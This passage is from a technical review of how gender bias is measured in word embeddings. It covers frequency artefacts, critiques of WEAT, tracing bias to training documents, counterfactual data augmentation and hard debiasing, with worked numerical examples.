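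They support the argument with analogies that have nothing to do with gender. "Man is to apple as woman is to" returns "apples". They tried the same template on 550 such word pairs, and it returned the second word of the pair 22% of the time overall and 76% of the time when that word was the plural of the first. An analogy can therefore look meaningful when the method has only found a close neighbour of the input word.

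This is a good reason not to treat analogies as evidence of bias, but gender may still have played a part in this one. Similarity makes "homemaker" a candidate, and the gender term favours candidates that lean female. "Homemaker" has the most female projection of all the occupations Bolukbasi and colleagues scored in this embedding, so the gender term probably helped make it the answer. The projection is better evidence than the analogy because it isolates the gender term.

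Zhang and colleagues also criticize the procedure that Bolukbasi and colleagues used to generate 150 analogies from "she" and "he". Of these analogies, 29 were judged stereotyped by at least half the crowd workers. The procedure considers only pairs of words that are close together, but among these it selects the pairs whose difference is most nearly parallel to the difference between "she" and "he". Zhang and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that it simply returns similar words.

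### Word frequency

Male words tend to be more common in text than female ones. In the 2021 English Wikipedia, "he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times. This imbalance may itself be a bias, but a projection score should measure only whether "nurse" appears in more female contexts than "surgeon".

Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2022), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics Based on Word Embeddings*, found that the score tracks word frequency as well as gender. They scored each word by its average cosine with eight male words minus its average with eight female words. In a widely used set of GloVe vectors, roughly the 3,000 most frequent words leaned male on average, and rarer words leaned female. In the Google News vectors, the 100 most frequent words leaned strongly male. The pattern was similar in SGNS and GloVe vectors they trained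 on Wikipedia.

To test whether frequent words really have more male associations, Valentini and colleagues randomly shuffled all the words in Wikipedia, trained new embeddings and scored the words again. Shuffling preserves the frequency of every word but destroys its contexts, so "nurse" is no more likely to appear near "she" than its frequency implies. A sound measure should show no pattern in the shuffled text, but averaged over five shuffles, more frequent words scored as more male with both algorithms. The effect was large for words that occur more than about 10,000 times, which make up only about 5% of the vocabulary but probably include many of the common words that bias studies score. A measure based directly on co-occurrence counts showed no clear dependence on frequency, though its scores skewed slightly male throughout.

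This seems to happen because embeddings encode how common a word is. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings and Its Impact on Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Sosa and colleagues, 2022) found that pairs of frequent words have higher cosines on average than other pairs, even when the text is shuffled. Shuffling removes a frequent word's distinctive contexts, so little besides frequency is left to shape its vector. A common word then tends to resemble "he" more than "she" simply because "he" is more common than "she". Similarity depended on frequency in all 78 training configurations of SGNS, GloVe and the related algorithm FastText.

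The same researchers then varied the frequency of one pronoun. They deleted random sentences containing "he" from the real Wikipedia until it occurred only a million, 100,000 or 10,000 times, while "she" still occurred more than three million times. Because the deletions were random, the remaining uses of "he" were still typical, so the ideal score, the log ratio of P(w | he) to P(w | she), should hardly have changed. They retrained the embeddings each time and rescored 4,384 words from the Glasgow Norms, a set of about 5,500 English words that people have rated on a scale from feminine to masculine.

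The scores changed substantially, and differently for each algorithm. With SGNS, only high-frequency words moved, becoming more female as "he" became rarer. With FastText, words of all frequencies moved in that direction, until nearly all of them leaned female. GloVe scores changed most, because frequent words moved toward whichever pronoun was more common and rare words toward the less common one. Once "he" was rare enough, "war", "battle", "new" and "art" all had more female GloVe scores than "hostess", and "lioness" could score as more male than "wrestler". Removing sentences with "she" instead had the corresponding effect in GloVe and SGNS but not in FastText, and Valentini and colleagues had no explanation for the exception.

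Both sets of experiments tested differences of cosines. The findings also apply to a projection onto an averaged direction if the analyst first scales the vectors to length 1, because the two scores are then the same up to a constant. For a direction from principal component analysis (PCA), the findings only suggest a possible problem. PCA finds what the pair differences share, which will include frequency if the male word is usually the more common one. In Wikipedia, "he", "his", "man" and "son" are more frequent than their counterparts, but "girl" and "female" are more frequent than "boy" and "male". Some of the effect should therefore cancel in a mixed set of pairs if the gender differences are larger than the frequency differences, which isn't guaranteed. When Valentini and colleagues applied PCA to word vectors from across the vocabulary, the top two components closely followed frequency,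 so frequency is a large source of variation that a principal component could pick up. How much of it remains in a typical gender direction is an open question.

### Two proofs against WEAT

Ethayarajh and colleagues use two proofs to criticise WEAT, which compares two sets of target words by their average cosines with two sets of attribute words. One proof shows that a word with equal inner products with "he" and "she" gets a neutral WEAT score only if the two pronouns are equally frequent or both products are zero. This is because a cosine divides by vector length, and earlier work had found that the squared length of a word's vector rises linearly with the logarithm of the word's frequency.

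This problem differs from the one in the shuffled corpus and can work in the opposite direction. Dividing by a greater vector length makes the cosine smaller, so a neutral word with positive dot products would lean toward the rarer pronoun. In the shuffled Wikipedia, frequent words leaned toward the more common pronoun.

The other proof shows that when each target set contains one word, the effect size is always 2 or −2, because the standard deviation of two scores is half the distance between them.

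Ethayarajh and colleagues show how easily an analyst could exploit the choice of attribute words. "Door" scores as more male than "curtain" when the attribute words are "masculine" and "feminine", but as more female when they are "man" and "woman". Both results have an effect size of 2 and a p-value of 0. These p-values mean very little because there are only two ways to assign two words to two sets, so the share of assignments that score higher than the observed one can only be 0 or one half.

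The effect-size proof is decisive against tests with one word in each target set but has little bearing on tests with larger sets. Caliskan and colleagues used eight words in each target set for their gender tests, which allows 12,870 splits and doesn't force the effect size to its maximum. Their comparison of mathematics and arts words, for example, had an effect size of 1.06 and a p-value of 0.018. Ethayarajh and colleagues attach no significance test to RIPA because they have a broader objection to such p-values. They argue that the reliability of an association depends on how often the words occur together in the corpus, and the vectors alone don't contain that information.

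Ethayarajh and colleagues also apply the frequency proof to cosine projection. It matters when the analyst scales "he" and "she" to length 1 before subtracting them, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did. Subtracting the raw vectors avoids the problem. The effect-size proof doesn't apply, because a projection score isn't divided by the spread of the target words. But the reversal of "door" and "curtain" also occurs with cosine projection, because a WEAT word score is a cosine projection times a constant.

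### Checks to run

A good first step is to rank the whole vocabulary along the direction and read both ends of the list. In their reproduction of *Bad Seeds*, van der Togt and colleagues did this with an embedding of *New York Times* articles. Correctly matched gender pairs gave a direction with male words at one end and female words at the other. Shuffling the words among the pairs mixed male and female words at the ends, and random pairs gave a direction with no gendered words at either end. They also measured the separation with coherence, the difference between the average ranks of the male and female base words.

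The next step is to compute each word's score with several base pairs separately, as well as with the combined direction, and report the range. Plurals are worth including too. If the sign depends on the pair, the word has no clear gender association in this embedding. Published word lists also need this check. Van der Togt and colleagues found that the lists different papers had used to represent "female" varied greatly in their similarity to "unpleasantness".

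The target words need a comparison group. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) points out that many bias studies use small word lists and no neutral control words. Because of the frequency effect, the control words should be about as common as the target words. If occupation words that each occur 50,000 times lean male by 0.03, and unrelated nouns of the same frequency do too, the occupation words' scores are not evidence of a stereotype. This comparison works even when the embedding's training text is unavailable.

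An analyst who has the corpus can shuffle it, retrain the embedding, and repeat the whole calculation, preferably several times. The analyst has to recompute the gender direction from each shuffled embedding, because each training run produces its own coordinate system and a direction from one run is meaningless in another. Any relationship between score and frequency in the shuffled version is an artefact. To remedy this, Valentini and colleagues suggest either choosing male and female words with similar average frequencies or duplicating documents before training until the frequencies match. They acknowledge that balancing many words at once is difficult.

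Retraining on the original text with different random seeds shows how much of a score is due to chance. In *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) trained 32 embeddings for each combination of three corpora and two algorithms, SGNS and GloVe. They used the intra-class correlation, which is close to 1 when scores are consistent from run to run. It was above 0.6, which they consider acceptable, for most words and most of their 23 base pairs. In the SGNS embeddings of Wikipedia articles, it fell below 0.5 for 0.01% of the 10,000 common words they tested and 0.1% of the full vocabulary, so the check is most useful for rare words.

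Retraining with new random seeds uses the same text, so it can't show whether a score depends on a few unusual documents. To test this, van der Togt and colleagues resampled the documents and trained 20 embeddings per corpus. Scores that are consistent across seeds or samples may still be inaccurate, since a frequency artefact will reappear in every run.

The remaining check is to compare the scores with human ratings, such as the Glasgow Norms or new ratings of the words under study. A test for stereotypes should leave out words that are gendered by definition, such as "daughter" and "grandpa", because they can produce a high correlation on their own. Computing the correlation separately for groups of words with similar frequency also helps. If the scores still follow the ratings within each group, differences in frequency can't explain the correlation.

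## Tracing where an association comes from

To explain why "nurse" has a female-leaning score in an embedding, an analyst has to compare the score with word counts from the corpus, or change the corpus, retrain the embedding and see whether the score changes.

### Why simple counts mislead

Counting how often gendered words come directly before "nurse" gives the wrong answer because of a distortion called reporting bias. "Male nurse" is more common than "female nurse", and Bolukbasi and colleagues add that "female quarterback" is many times more common than "male quarterback", so by this count nurses would be more male than quarterbacks.

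Counting words over a wider window avoids much of this problem. A writer who never uses the phrase "female nurse" may still write "the nurse said she was tired", and the count will include that "she". Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, used a ten-word window on Wikipedia. They compared how likely a word is to appear near any of eight female words, such as "she" and "sister", with how likely it is to appear near any of eight male words. "Nurse" was 3.73 times as likely to appear near the female words as near the male ones.

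The logarithm of this ratio has a simple confidence interval, which a projection score lacks. Its standard error is approximately

√(1/f₁ + 1/f₂)

where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of times the word appears near female and male words. If a word appears 100 times near female words and 25 times near male words, the standard error is 0.22, and the 95% interval extends 0.44 to either side of the log ratio.

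The counts also matched employment figures about as well as embeddings did. Across occupations, the log ratio correlated at 0.69 with the percentage of women, compared with 0.71 for scores from both SGNS and GloVe embeddings trained on the same text. Plain counts therefore seem to capture much of what an embedding does about occupations. They are less useful for words that rarely appear near any gendered word, because an embedding can still draw on the contexts of synonyms.

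### From counts to the projection score

For SGNS, the projection score should itself be proportional to a log ratio of this kind. Ethayarajh and colleagues derive this for vectors with no reconstruction error, meaning that they reproduce the corpus statistics exactly. With "he" and "she" as the only base pair, the score of a word w is

w · g = w · (he − she) / |he − she|

The SGNS equation gives the product of a word vector and a context vector, but this score contains only word vectors. To bridge the gap, Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that every word's context vector is its word vector multiplied by the same constant λ. If he′ and she′ are the context vectors of the two pronouns, then

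w · (he − she) = (1/λ) w · (he′ − she′)

Subtracting the SGNS equation for "she" from the one for "he" again leaves a log ratio:

w · (he′ − she′) = PMI(w, he) − PMI(w, she) = log [ P(w | he) / P(w | she) ]

Dividing by λ and by the length of the difference vector gives

w · g = K log [ P(w | he) / P(w | she) ], where K = 1 / (λ |he − she|)

K is the same for every word, so under these assumptions two words can have different scores only if their ratios differ.

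The length |he − she| can also be estimated from the corpus. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, proved that

λ |he − she|² = α − csPMI(he, she)

where α is a constant and csPMI is the PMI of the two words plus the logarithm of the probability that they occur together. The proof needs the further assumption that the words recur within their own context windows at a common rate.

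GloVe leads to a similar formula with an extra term, the difference between the constants that the algorithm learns for "he" and "she". This term shifts every word's score by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change, but a score of zero may no longer mean that a word is equally likely to appear near either pronoun.

### Comparing the corpus with the embedding

Ethayarajh and colleagues used the SGNS formula to calculate the scores implied by Wikipedia's statistics, then compared them with the scores in an embedding trained on Wikipedia. They averaged both sets of scores over ten base pairs. They used 164 gender-specific words, 68 stereotyped words, and 200 other words drawn at random from those that occur at least 10,000 times.

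| Word | Group | Score implied by corpus | Score in embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | stereotyped | −0.190 | −1.047 |
| housekeeper | stereotyped | −0.132 | −0.927 |
| doctor | stereotyped | −0.135 | −0.059 |
| architect | stereotyped | −0.063 | 0.162 |
| queen | gender-specific | −0.365 | −0.826 |
| king | gender-specific | 0.058 | 0.200 |
| ballpark | random | 0.254 | 0.050 |
| hormonal | random | −0.326 | −0.551 |
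| *Average size, ignoring sign* | stereotyped | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| | gender-specific | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| | random | 0.125 | 0.119 |

The average score grew substantially for stereotyped and gender-specific words. For random words it changed by −0.006, which is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.84). Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that SGNS amplifies the gender association of the first two groups but doesn't make most of the vocabulary more gendered.

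A rough calculation shows how large the change for "nurse" is. Family pairs such as "boy" and "girl" have an average csPMI of about −11.2, which makes K about 0.31 with the constants that Ethayarajh and colleagues used. A score of −0.190 then means that "nurse" is about 1.8 times as likely to appear near the female word as near the male word, while a score of −1.047 would mean about 28 times as likely. Even the ratio of 3.73 from the direct count implies a score of only about −0.41.

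"Architect" is a weaker example because its change of sign could be ordinary reconstruction error. It leans slightly female in the corpus and male in the embedding, a shift of 0.225. "Hormonal" shifted by the same amount and "ballpark" by 0.204, although both are in the random group, where the average size of the scores barely changed. "Doctor" also leans female in the corpus, but its score moved closer to zero in the embedding, so not every stereotyped word shows amplification.

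The choice of words may also exaggerate the average. The stereotyped words came from analogies that Bolukbasi and colleagues generated with the Google News embedding. Words that stand out as gendered in one embedding are likely to stand out in another, even if they stand out less in plain counts. A list compiled without using any embedding would be a fairer test.

### Amplification through shared contexts

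Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the amplification to second-order association. An embedding with a few hundred dimensions can't store a separate value for every pair of words, so words that share contexts end up closer together than their own co-occurrence would justify. For example, "nurse" may share contexts with other words that are common near "she", which would move its vector toward "she" as well. The same process makes embeddings useful for rare words and synonyms.

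A simulation supports part of this explanation. *Second-order Co-occurrence Sensitivity of Skip-Gram with Negative Sampling* (2019) used artificial data in which words shared contexts at different orders. Much like singular value decomposition, a standard way of compressing a table of counts, SGNS captured the second-order information, while PMI did not. Nobody has shown that this sensitivity in SGNS accounts for the change in "nurse".

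The comparison also depends on assumptions that hold only approximately. According to the earlier proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues, the squared distance between two word vectors should be an exact linear function of their csPMI, but the correlation was only 0.502 for word pairs they sampled from Wikipedia. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) compared trained word2vec vectors with vectors reconstructed from a PMI table of the same small corpus, and for most words the correlation was between 0.5 and 0.8. The assumption about words recurring in their own contexts is also doubtful. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (2022) notes that the PMI of a word with itself is typically positive for some words and negative for others.

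Ethayarajh and colleagues also had to estimate the two constants. They set λ to 1 because earlier work suggested a value near that, and α to −1 because it best fit the lengths of the ten gender differences. Wrong values would make the corpus scores too large or too small, but by nearly the same factor for every word. Such errors could therefore create or hide an overall increase, but they couldn't easily explain why scores for stereotyped words grew by 78% on average from corpus to embedding while scores for random words didn't grow. A more serious problem may be the assumption that context vectors are scaled copies of word vectors. If it fails, and fails worse for some words than for others, the difference between corpus and embedding scores would partly measure that failure. This possibility partly overlaps with the second-order explanation, because second-order similarity is one reason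 the product of two word vectors can exceed what their co-occurrence implies.

### Tracing a score to documents

A corpus-wide ratio doesn't identify the texts responsible for it. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, by Marc-Etienne Brunet and colleagues, introduced a method for estimating how much each document contributes to an embedding's bias. They define the differential bias of a document as the bias of the embedding trained on the full corpus minus the bias of one trained without that document. A positive value means the document increases the measured bias.

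The direct way to find this value is to remove the document and retrain. Doing this for each of the 1.4 million *New York Times* articles in the corpus would take 1.4 million training runs. The effect of a typical article is also far smaller than the random variation between runs, so a single retraining would reveal little.

Brunet and colleagues instead used influence functions, a statistical technique for estimating how a fitted model would change if some of its data changed. Training adjusts the model's values to minimise a loss function, whose slope is zero at the minimum. Removing a document changes the co-occurrence counts and therefore the loss, so the slope at the old minimum is no longer zero. Dividing the new slope by the curvature of the loss and reversing the sign gives an estimate of how far the minimum has moved. For example, in one dimension, a slope of 0.2 and a curvature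 of 4 mean that the minimum has moved by about −0.05.

For a whole embedding, the curvature is a matrix called the Hessian. For their *New York Times* embedding it would have about 86 million rows and as many columns, which is far too large to use. They therefore treated GloVe's context vectors and learned constants as fixed. Each word vector then depends only on that word's own co-occurrence counts, and the Hessian splits into one block of 200 by 200 numbers per word. The new vector of a word is approximately

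w_new ≈ w − H⁻¹ (s_new − s_old)

where H is the block for that word, and s_old and s_new are the slopes of the loss at w before and after the removal. The bias measure was the WEAT effect size for eight science words and eight arts words, compared with eight male and eight female words. Only these 32 vectors matter for the score, so for each document the method needs to update only the test words that appear in it.

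To check the estimates, they removed sets of documents from the *New York Times* and Simple English Wikipedia and retrained five embeddings for each set. They measured bias with the science and arts test and a second test on musical instruments and weapons. In all four combinations of corpus and test, the estimated and actual biases agreed with an r² of at least 0.985. When a removal reversed the bias, the estimates were too small but still ranked the sets correctly. Removing a targeted set changed the bias significantly in 38 of 40 cases, compared with 2 of 36 for randomly chosen control sets.

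This is strong evidence that the method works for groups of influential documents. It doesn't directly confirm the estimate for any single article, since even the smallest sets contained ten documents.

Removing 1,000 *New York Times* articles, 0.07% of the corpus, reversed the association of science with men. In Simple English Wikipedia, removing the ten documents with the highest estimates reduced the effect size by 40%. When Brunet and colleagues instead chose ten documents by calculating how each removal would change the association in a table of PMI values, the reduction was only 4%. Yet across 2,000 random word sets, WEAT scores from the *New York Times* PMI table tracked the GloVe scores fairly well (r² = 0.725). A count-based measure can therefore approximate an embedding's overall bias and still be poor at finding the documents behind it. The ten-document results are less certain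 than the others, because the two targeted sets that made no significant difference each contained ten documents.

The score reflects a balance between articles that raise it and articles that lower it. Brunet and colleagues reversed it by removing the 0.07% of articles that shifted it most in one direction. This doesn't mean that those articles contained all the bias. Most articles had almost no estimated effect.

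The articles' effect isn't specific to GloVe or to WEAT. Removing the 10,000 articles that most increased the bias in GloVe also lowered the effect size from 1.35 to 0.11 in the version of word2vec that predicts a word from its context (SGNS does the reverse). When Brunet and colleagues built a gender axis from the male and female test words, the projections of the science and arts words onto it also moved in the expected directions.

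### What the influential articles contain

Most of the 50 most influential *New York Times* articles make intuitive sense. Obituaries of male astronomers and a list of new members of the Academy of Sciences, nearly all of them men, increased the bias. "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky" reduced it, even though it is about discrimination. The article that reduced it most was about the risks of hormone therapy. Judging by its title, it linked women with science as patients or research subjects. If so, an article can weaken the association between men and science without portraying any woman as a scientist.

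Some of the most influential articles contained none of the science or arts test words. They contained synonyms of those words and some of the male or female words, so they must have acted through the gendered words' vectors. For example, an article about a woman who studies galaxies could bring "her" closer to "astronomy" without using the word "astronomy". Searching only for sentences that contain both a gendered word and a science or arts test word would miss these articles.

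Silva, Chopra and Gombolay (2022), in *Cross-Loss Influence Functions to Explain Deep Network Representations*, found the same pattern with a version of the method for skip-gram embeddings. In a test of whether names were associated with pleasant words, two of the most influential sentences were definitions of Jewish self-hatred and Islamophobia, though neither contained any of the test's names or pleasant words. The link was probably that African-American names had an average cosine similarity of 0.12 with the religious terms, twice the figure for European-American names. To test their findings, Silva and colleagues trained the model further, reversing the effect of sentences that increased the bias and training again on those that reduced it. The gender and career effect size fell from 0.48 to 0.01. Swapping the two sets of sentences made the bias worse.

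A large effect can also come from a weakness in the test. Brunet and colleagues noticed that many of the influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their sets. The rarer a test word was, the more its position shifted when they removed articles (r² = 0.828 with the logarithm of frequency). WEAT gives each of the eight words in a set equal weight, so someone could manipulate the result with a few documents that contain the rarest words in the sets. This helps explain how 0.07% of the articles could reverse the effect. Before concluding that a few texts are responsible for a bias, an analyst should repeat the test without its rare words.

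Differential bias can also guide training without deleting any documents. McGovern (2021), in *A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings*, gave less weight to the co-occurrence counts of documents that increased the bias and more to those that reduced it. On Simple English Wikipedia, this lowered the science and arts effect size from 0.577 to 0.461. McGovern notes that the weights are specific to the chosen test and must be recalculated for any other. The starting value may be imprecise, because Brunet and colleagues reported 0.957 for a corpus of the same size with the same listed training settings.

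### Rewriting the text before training

Removing a document also removes its topic and style, so a more specific experiment is to change only the gendered words. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) introduced counterfactual data augmentation, which adds a copy of the corpus with words such as "he" and "she" or "actor" and "actress" swapped. "The woman cleaned the kitchen" then also appears as "the man cleaned the kitchen". If an association comes from which gendered words a word appears near, the augmentation should remove it, because every context of "he" is now also a context of "she".

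A refined version leaves a word unchanged if it refers to someone with a name, which keeps "Elizabeth" from being referred to as "he". Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) point out in *It's All in the Name* that this rule would also leave the pronoun unchanged in "Tom ... He is a successful and powerful executive", so the copy would repeat the association between "he" and "executive".

They solved this by exchanging the names too. They took the 2,500 most frequent names of each gender from US Social Security records and paired names that were similar in frequency and in how exclusively one gender used them. Pairing a common name with a rare one would have defeated the purpose, because the rare name would have taken over the common name's contexts. They also tried replacing words in a random half of the documents instead of adding a copy of the corpus, because duplication gives almost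 every word an even count, which doesn't happen in natural text.

The table shows WEAT effect sizes in word2vec embeddings trained on Gigaword, a collection of news text, and on Wikipedia. A positive value means that mathematics or science is associated with men.

| Change to the text | Gigaword: maths vs. art | Gigaword: science vs. arts | Wikipedia: maths vs. art | Wikipedia: science vs. arts |
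|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.64 | 1.51 |
| Gendered words exchanged in a copy | 0.67 | 1.05 | 1.58 | 1.66 |
| Words and names exchanged in a copy | −0.49 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 1.54 |
| Words and names exchanged in half the documents | −0.19 | 0.48 | 1.05 | 1.37 |

When Hall Maudslay and colleagues exchanged names as well as gendered words in Gigaword, no statistically significant association remained in either test. Because they kept the algorithm the same, this is causal evidence that how the text used those words and names produced at least part of the original association. Names apparently contributed a good deal, since exchanging gendered words alone had a much smaller effect.

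The Wikipedia results are harder to explain. If exchanging words had made the contexts of "he" and "she" identical, the effect should have almost disappeared, but it hardly changed. One possible reason is that a simple exchange is imperfect, since "her" corresponds to both "his" and "him". Another is that the WEAT effect size stays the same if every association shrinks by the same proportion, so the underlying associations may have weakened much more than the table suggests. Comparing projection scores before and after the exchange would help settle this.

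Hall Maudslay and colleagues also tested whether words that had leaned toward the same gender still formed clusters. Swapping gendered words and names in half the documents reduced the purity of these clusters by 58% in Gigaword and 39% in Wikipedia. However, a classifier could still identify which way a word had originally leaned 88.9% of the time in Wikipedia. Some of that accuracy may not come from stereotypes, since words such as "engineer" and "car" are also related for other reasons.

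The same kind of experiment works beyond static embeddings. *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (2020) applied it to the text used to train BERT. When the experiment replaced names, it worked best if the new name's gender was random rather than always the same as the original's or always the opposite.

### Equal scores, different causes

Four words could each score −0.3 for different reasons. The first may often appear near "she", while the second rarely does but shares contexts with words that do. The third word's score might come from a few unusual articles, and the fourth's from its frequency, since Valentini and colleagues found gendered scores even in shuffled text. We can't distinguish these cases from the projection score alone, but we often can by using the corpus. Co-occurrence counts should reveal the first case, and removing the unusual articles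 and retraining should reveal the third. If the score persists after shuffling the text and retraining, frequency is the likely explanation.

All these methods require the original training text, as Silva and colleagues acknowledge. If that text is unavailable, an analyst can only propose a cause or test it on a similar corpus.

Even a complete account of the corpus would not explain why people wrote it that way. An obituary of a male astronomer strengthens the association between men and science whether the writer held a stereotype or was reporting a death in a field with few women. Hall Maudslay and colleagues cite research that found Wikipedia's editors are less likely to consider women notable than men of equal stature. Fewer biographies of female scientists could therefore reflect the number of women in science, the editors' judgement or both, and the co-occurrence counts would be the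 same in each case.

Brunet and colleagues suggest combining differential bias with information about each document, which could show whether the measured bias comes mainly from certain authors, sections or years, but they don't report such an analysis. It would show whose articles affect the embedding most. Deciding whether those writers treated men and women differently would also require comparing their articles with the people and events they could have covered.

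## Removing the direction and what stays in the vectors

An analyst who can't retrain an embedding on different text can edit the finished vectors instead. The best-known method gives every gender-neutral word a projection score of exactly zero, but it barely changes how similar most of those words are to each other.

### Hard debiasing

Bolukbasi and colleagues called their method hard debiasing. It starts from a gender direction g and has two steps. The first, "neutralise", subtracts each gender-neutral word's component along g and scales the remainder back to length 1:

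w_new = (w − (w · g)g) / |w − (w · g)g|

This doesn't guarantee that a neutral word is equally similar to both members of a gendered pair, because the two members also differ in ways that g doesn't capture. In the Google News embedding, "babysit" is much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", and the gap is larger than for other pairs. Some of it would survive the first step. The second step, "equalise", therefore changes the gendered words. It replaces the parts of their vectors at right angles to g with the average of those parts, ν, and gives the two words opposite components along g:

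ν + √(1 − |ν|²) g and ν − √(1 − |ν|²) g

For example, suppose g is the first axis, "grandmother" is (−0.6, 0.8, 0), "grandfather" is (0.6, 0, 0.8), and "babysit" is (0, 0.8, 0.6) after neutralising. "Babysit" has a cosine of 0.64 with "grandmother" and 0.48 with "grandfather". Equalising changes the two grandparent vectors to (−0.82, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.82, 0.4, 0.4), and both cosines become 0.56.

Equalising also removes useful differences between words, such as the verb sense that "grandfather" has and "grandmother" lacks. Bolukbasi and colleagues offered a milder version, soft debiasing, which balances removing gender against preserving the original similarities, but it reduced bias less.

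After hard debiasing, crowd workers judged 6% of 150 automatically generated analogies for "she" and "he" to be stereotyped, down from 19%. Scores on three standard tests of embedding quality changed by at most 0.4 points.

The method also needs a list of words to leave alone, such as "queen", because gender is part of their meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues picked 218 gender-specific words using dictionary definitions, then trained a linear classifier to find more, for a total of 6,449 out of three million. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the extended list included "wolf_cub" and "Au_Lait" but not "godfather". Among strongly gendered analogies, debiasing with this list preserved 80.0% of the stereotyped ones but only 16.5% of the appropriate ones.

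Ethayarajh and colleagues computed a second direction from stereotyped pairs such as "doctor" and "midwife". They debiased a word only if its component along this direction was larger than its component along the ordinary gender direction. This preserved 94.9% of the appropriate analogies and 36.7% of the stereotyped ones. Kumar, Bhotia and colleagues (2020), in *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?*, used dictionaries instead of vectors to identify gender-specific words. On a test set of 704 words, their method recognised 81% of the gender-specific words, compared with 59% for the classifier.

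### Gender-neutral GloVe

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, changed the training instead. Their version of GloVe, called GN-GloVe, reserves the last coordinate of every vector for gender, so that users can keep or drop it. Training minimises

J = J_G + 0.8 J_D + 0.8 J_E

J_G is the ordinary GloVe loss. J_D gets smaller as words that are male by definition move away from words that are female by definition in the last coordinate. J_E uses only the other coordinates and is the sum of the gender-neutral words' squared projections onto a gender direction. The algorithm re-estimates this direction at the start of each pass through the data by averaging the differences between paired words.

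The penalty reduces the projections but doesn't eliminate them. In embeddings trained on Wikipedia, occupations' projections onto "he" minus "she" had an average size of 0.080 for ordinary GloVe, 0.052 for GN-GloVe and 0.019 for hard-debiased GloVe. The last figure may be above zero because hard debiasing doesn't change occupations listed as gender-specific.

GN-GloVe better preserved definitional gender. Zhao and colleagues wrote 440 questions, each with four word pairs, and checked which pair's difference was most similar to the difference between "he" and "she". GN-GloVe picked the definitional pair, such as "waiter" and "waitress", 97.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% for hard-debiased GloVe and 80.2% for the original. However, training had used 20 of the 22 definitional pairs as seed words. On the 40 questions that used the other two pairs, GN-GloVe scored 75%, hard-debiased GloVe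 25% and the original 57.5%.

### Why neighbours survive

To see what removing g does to the similarity of two words, write each vector as its component along g plus a remainder at right angles to it, w⊥. The inner product then splits into two terms:

w · v = (w · g)(v · g) + w⊥ · v⊥

Neutralising deletes the first term, the product of two numbers that are usually small. If two words each have a cosine of 0.08 with g, the average size for occupations in the Google News embedding, this term contributes only 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064 to their similarity. If their cosine with each other was 0.500 before the removal, it is 0.497 afterwards.

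The 0.08 is specific to that embedding. Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019), in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, trained SGNS on the same sample of Wikipedia with different numbers of dimensions and found that direct bias fell towards zero as dimensions were added. The number of dimensions often mattered more than the choice of corpus. They attribute the fall to a general property of cosines, since randomly chosen words also became less similar as dimensions increased. A direct bias figure is therefore meaningful mainly when compared with one from an embedding with the same number of dimensions and training settings.

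Even much larger gender components can leave a word's neighbours in place. In another invented embedding with g as the first axis, let "nurse" be (−0.3, 0.9, 0.316), "receptionist" (−0.3, 0.8, 0.520) and "captain" (0.3, 0.1, 0.949). All three have length 1, to rounding. Neutralising sets the first coordinate to zero and rescales the rest, so every projection score becomes zero. The cosines change as follows:

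| Pair | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse, receptionist | 0.974 | 0.972 |
| nurse, captain | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| receptionist, captain | 0.48 | 0.63 |

Removing the direction moves "captain" closer to the two female-leaning words, but "receptionist" is still by far the nearest neighbour of "nurse". The deleted term was 0.09 for this pair, and rescaling made up for nearly all of it because the remainders of the two vectors point in almost the same direction.

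This is what Gonen and Goldberg meant when they wrote that most word pairs keep their previous similarity "almost by definition". The algebra supports that claim, but it doesn't show that a word's surviving neighbours share its gender association. With different remainders, "nurse" could have been next to "captain". However, Gonen and Goldberg's clustering and classification experiments suggest that gendered neighbours survive in real embeddings.

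The same reasoning applies to GN-GloVe. Its extra penalty limits the projection of neutral words onto one direction, but the ordinary GloVe loss still trains the vectors to reproduce the co-occurrence counts, so words that share contexts still end up close together.

### Measuring indirect bias

Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed a measure of the indirect bias between two neutral words:

β(w, v) = [ w · v − (w⊥ · v⊥) / (|w⊥| |v⊥|) ] / (w · v)

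The term after the minus sign is the cosine of the two words after removing g, so β is the proportion of the original cosine that disappears. It is zero if removing g leaves the cosine unchanged, and negative if it brings the words closer together.

"Man Is to Computer Programmer as Woman Is to Homemaker?" reports β, the share of two words' similarity attributed to gender, for occupations along the direction from "football" to "softball". The five occupations furthest toward "softball" were "pitcher", "bookkeeper", "receptionist", "registered nurse" and "waitress". β with "softball" was −1% for "pitcher", which makes sense because softball has pitchers, but 67% for "receptionist" and 35% for "waitress". At the "football" end, β with "football" was 2% for "footballer", 31% for "businessman" and 42% for "maestro".

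After hard debiasing, "infielder" and "major leaguer" joined "pitcher" at the top of the softball list, and "receptionist" and "waitress" moved down. "Bookkeeper" fell only from second to fourth. Bolukbasi and colleagues called the results promising but acknowledged having no ground truth for indirect bias. Gonen and Goldberg complain that Bolukbasi and colleagues never measured how widespread indirect bias was before and after debiasing.

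In the three-word example, β is only about 0.3% for "nurse" and "receptionist", because it counts only the similarity that disappears when g is removed. If the second coordinate represented caring for and serving people, and the training text mostly described women doing such work, gender would be part of the reason the two words are close, but β would count that part as unrelated to gender.

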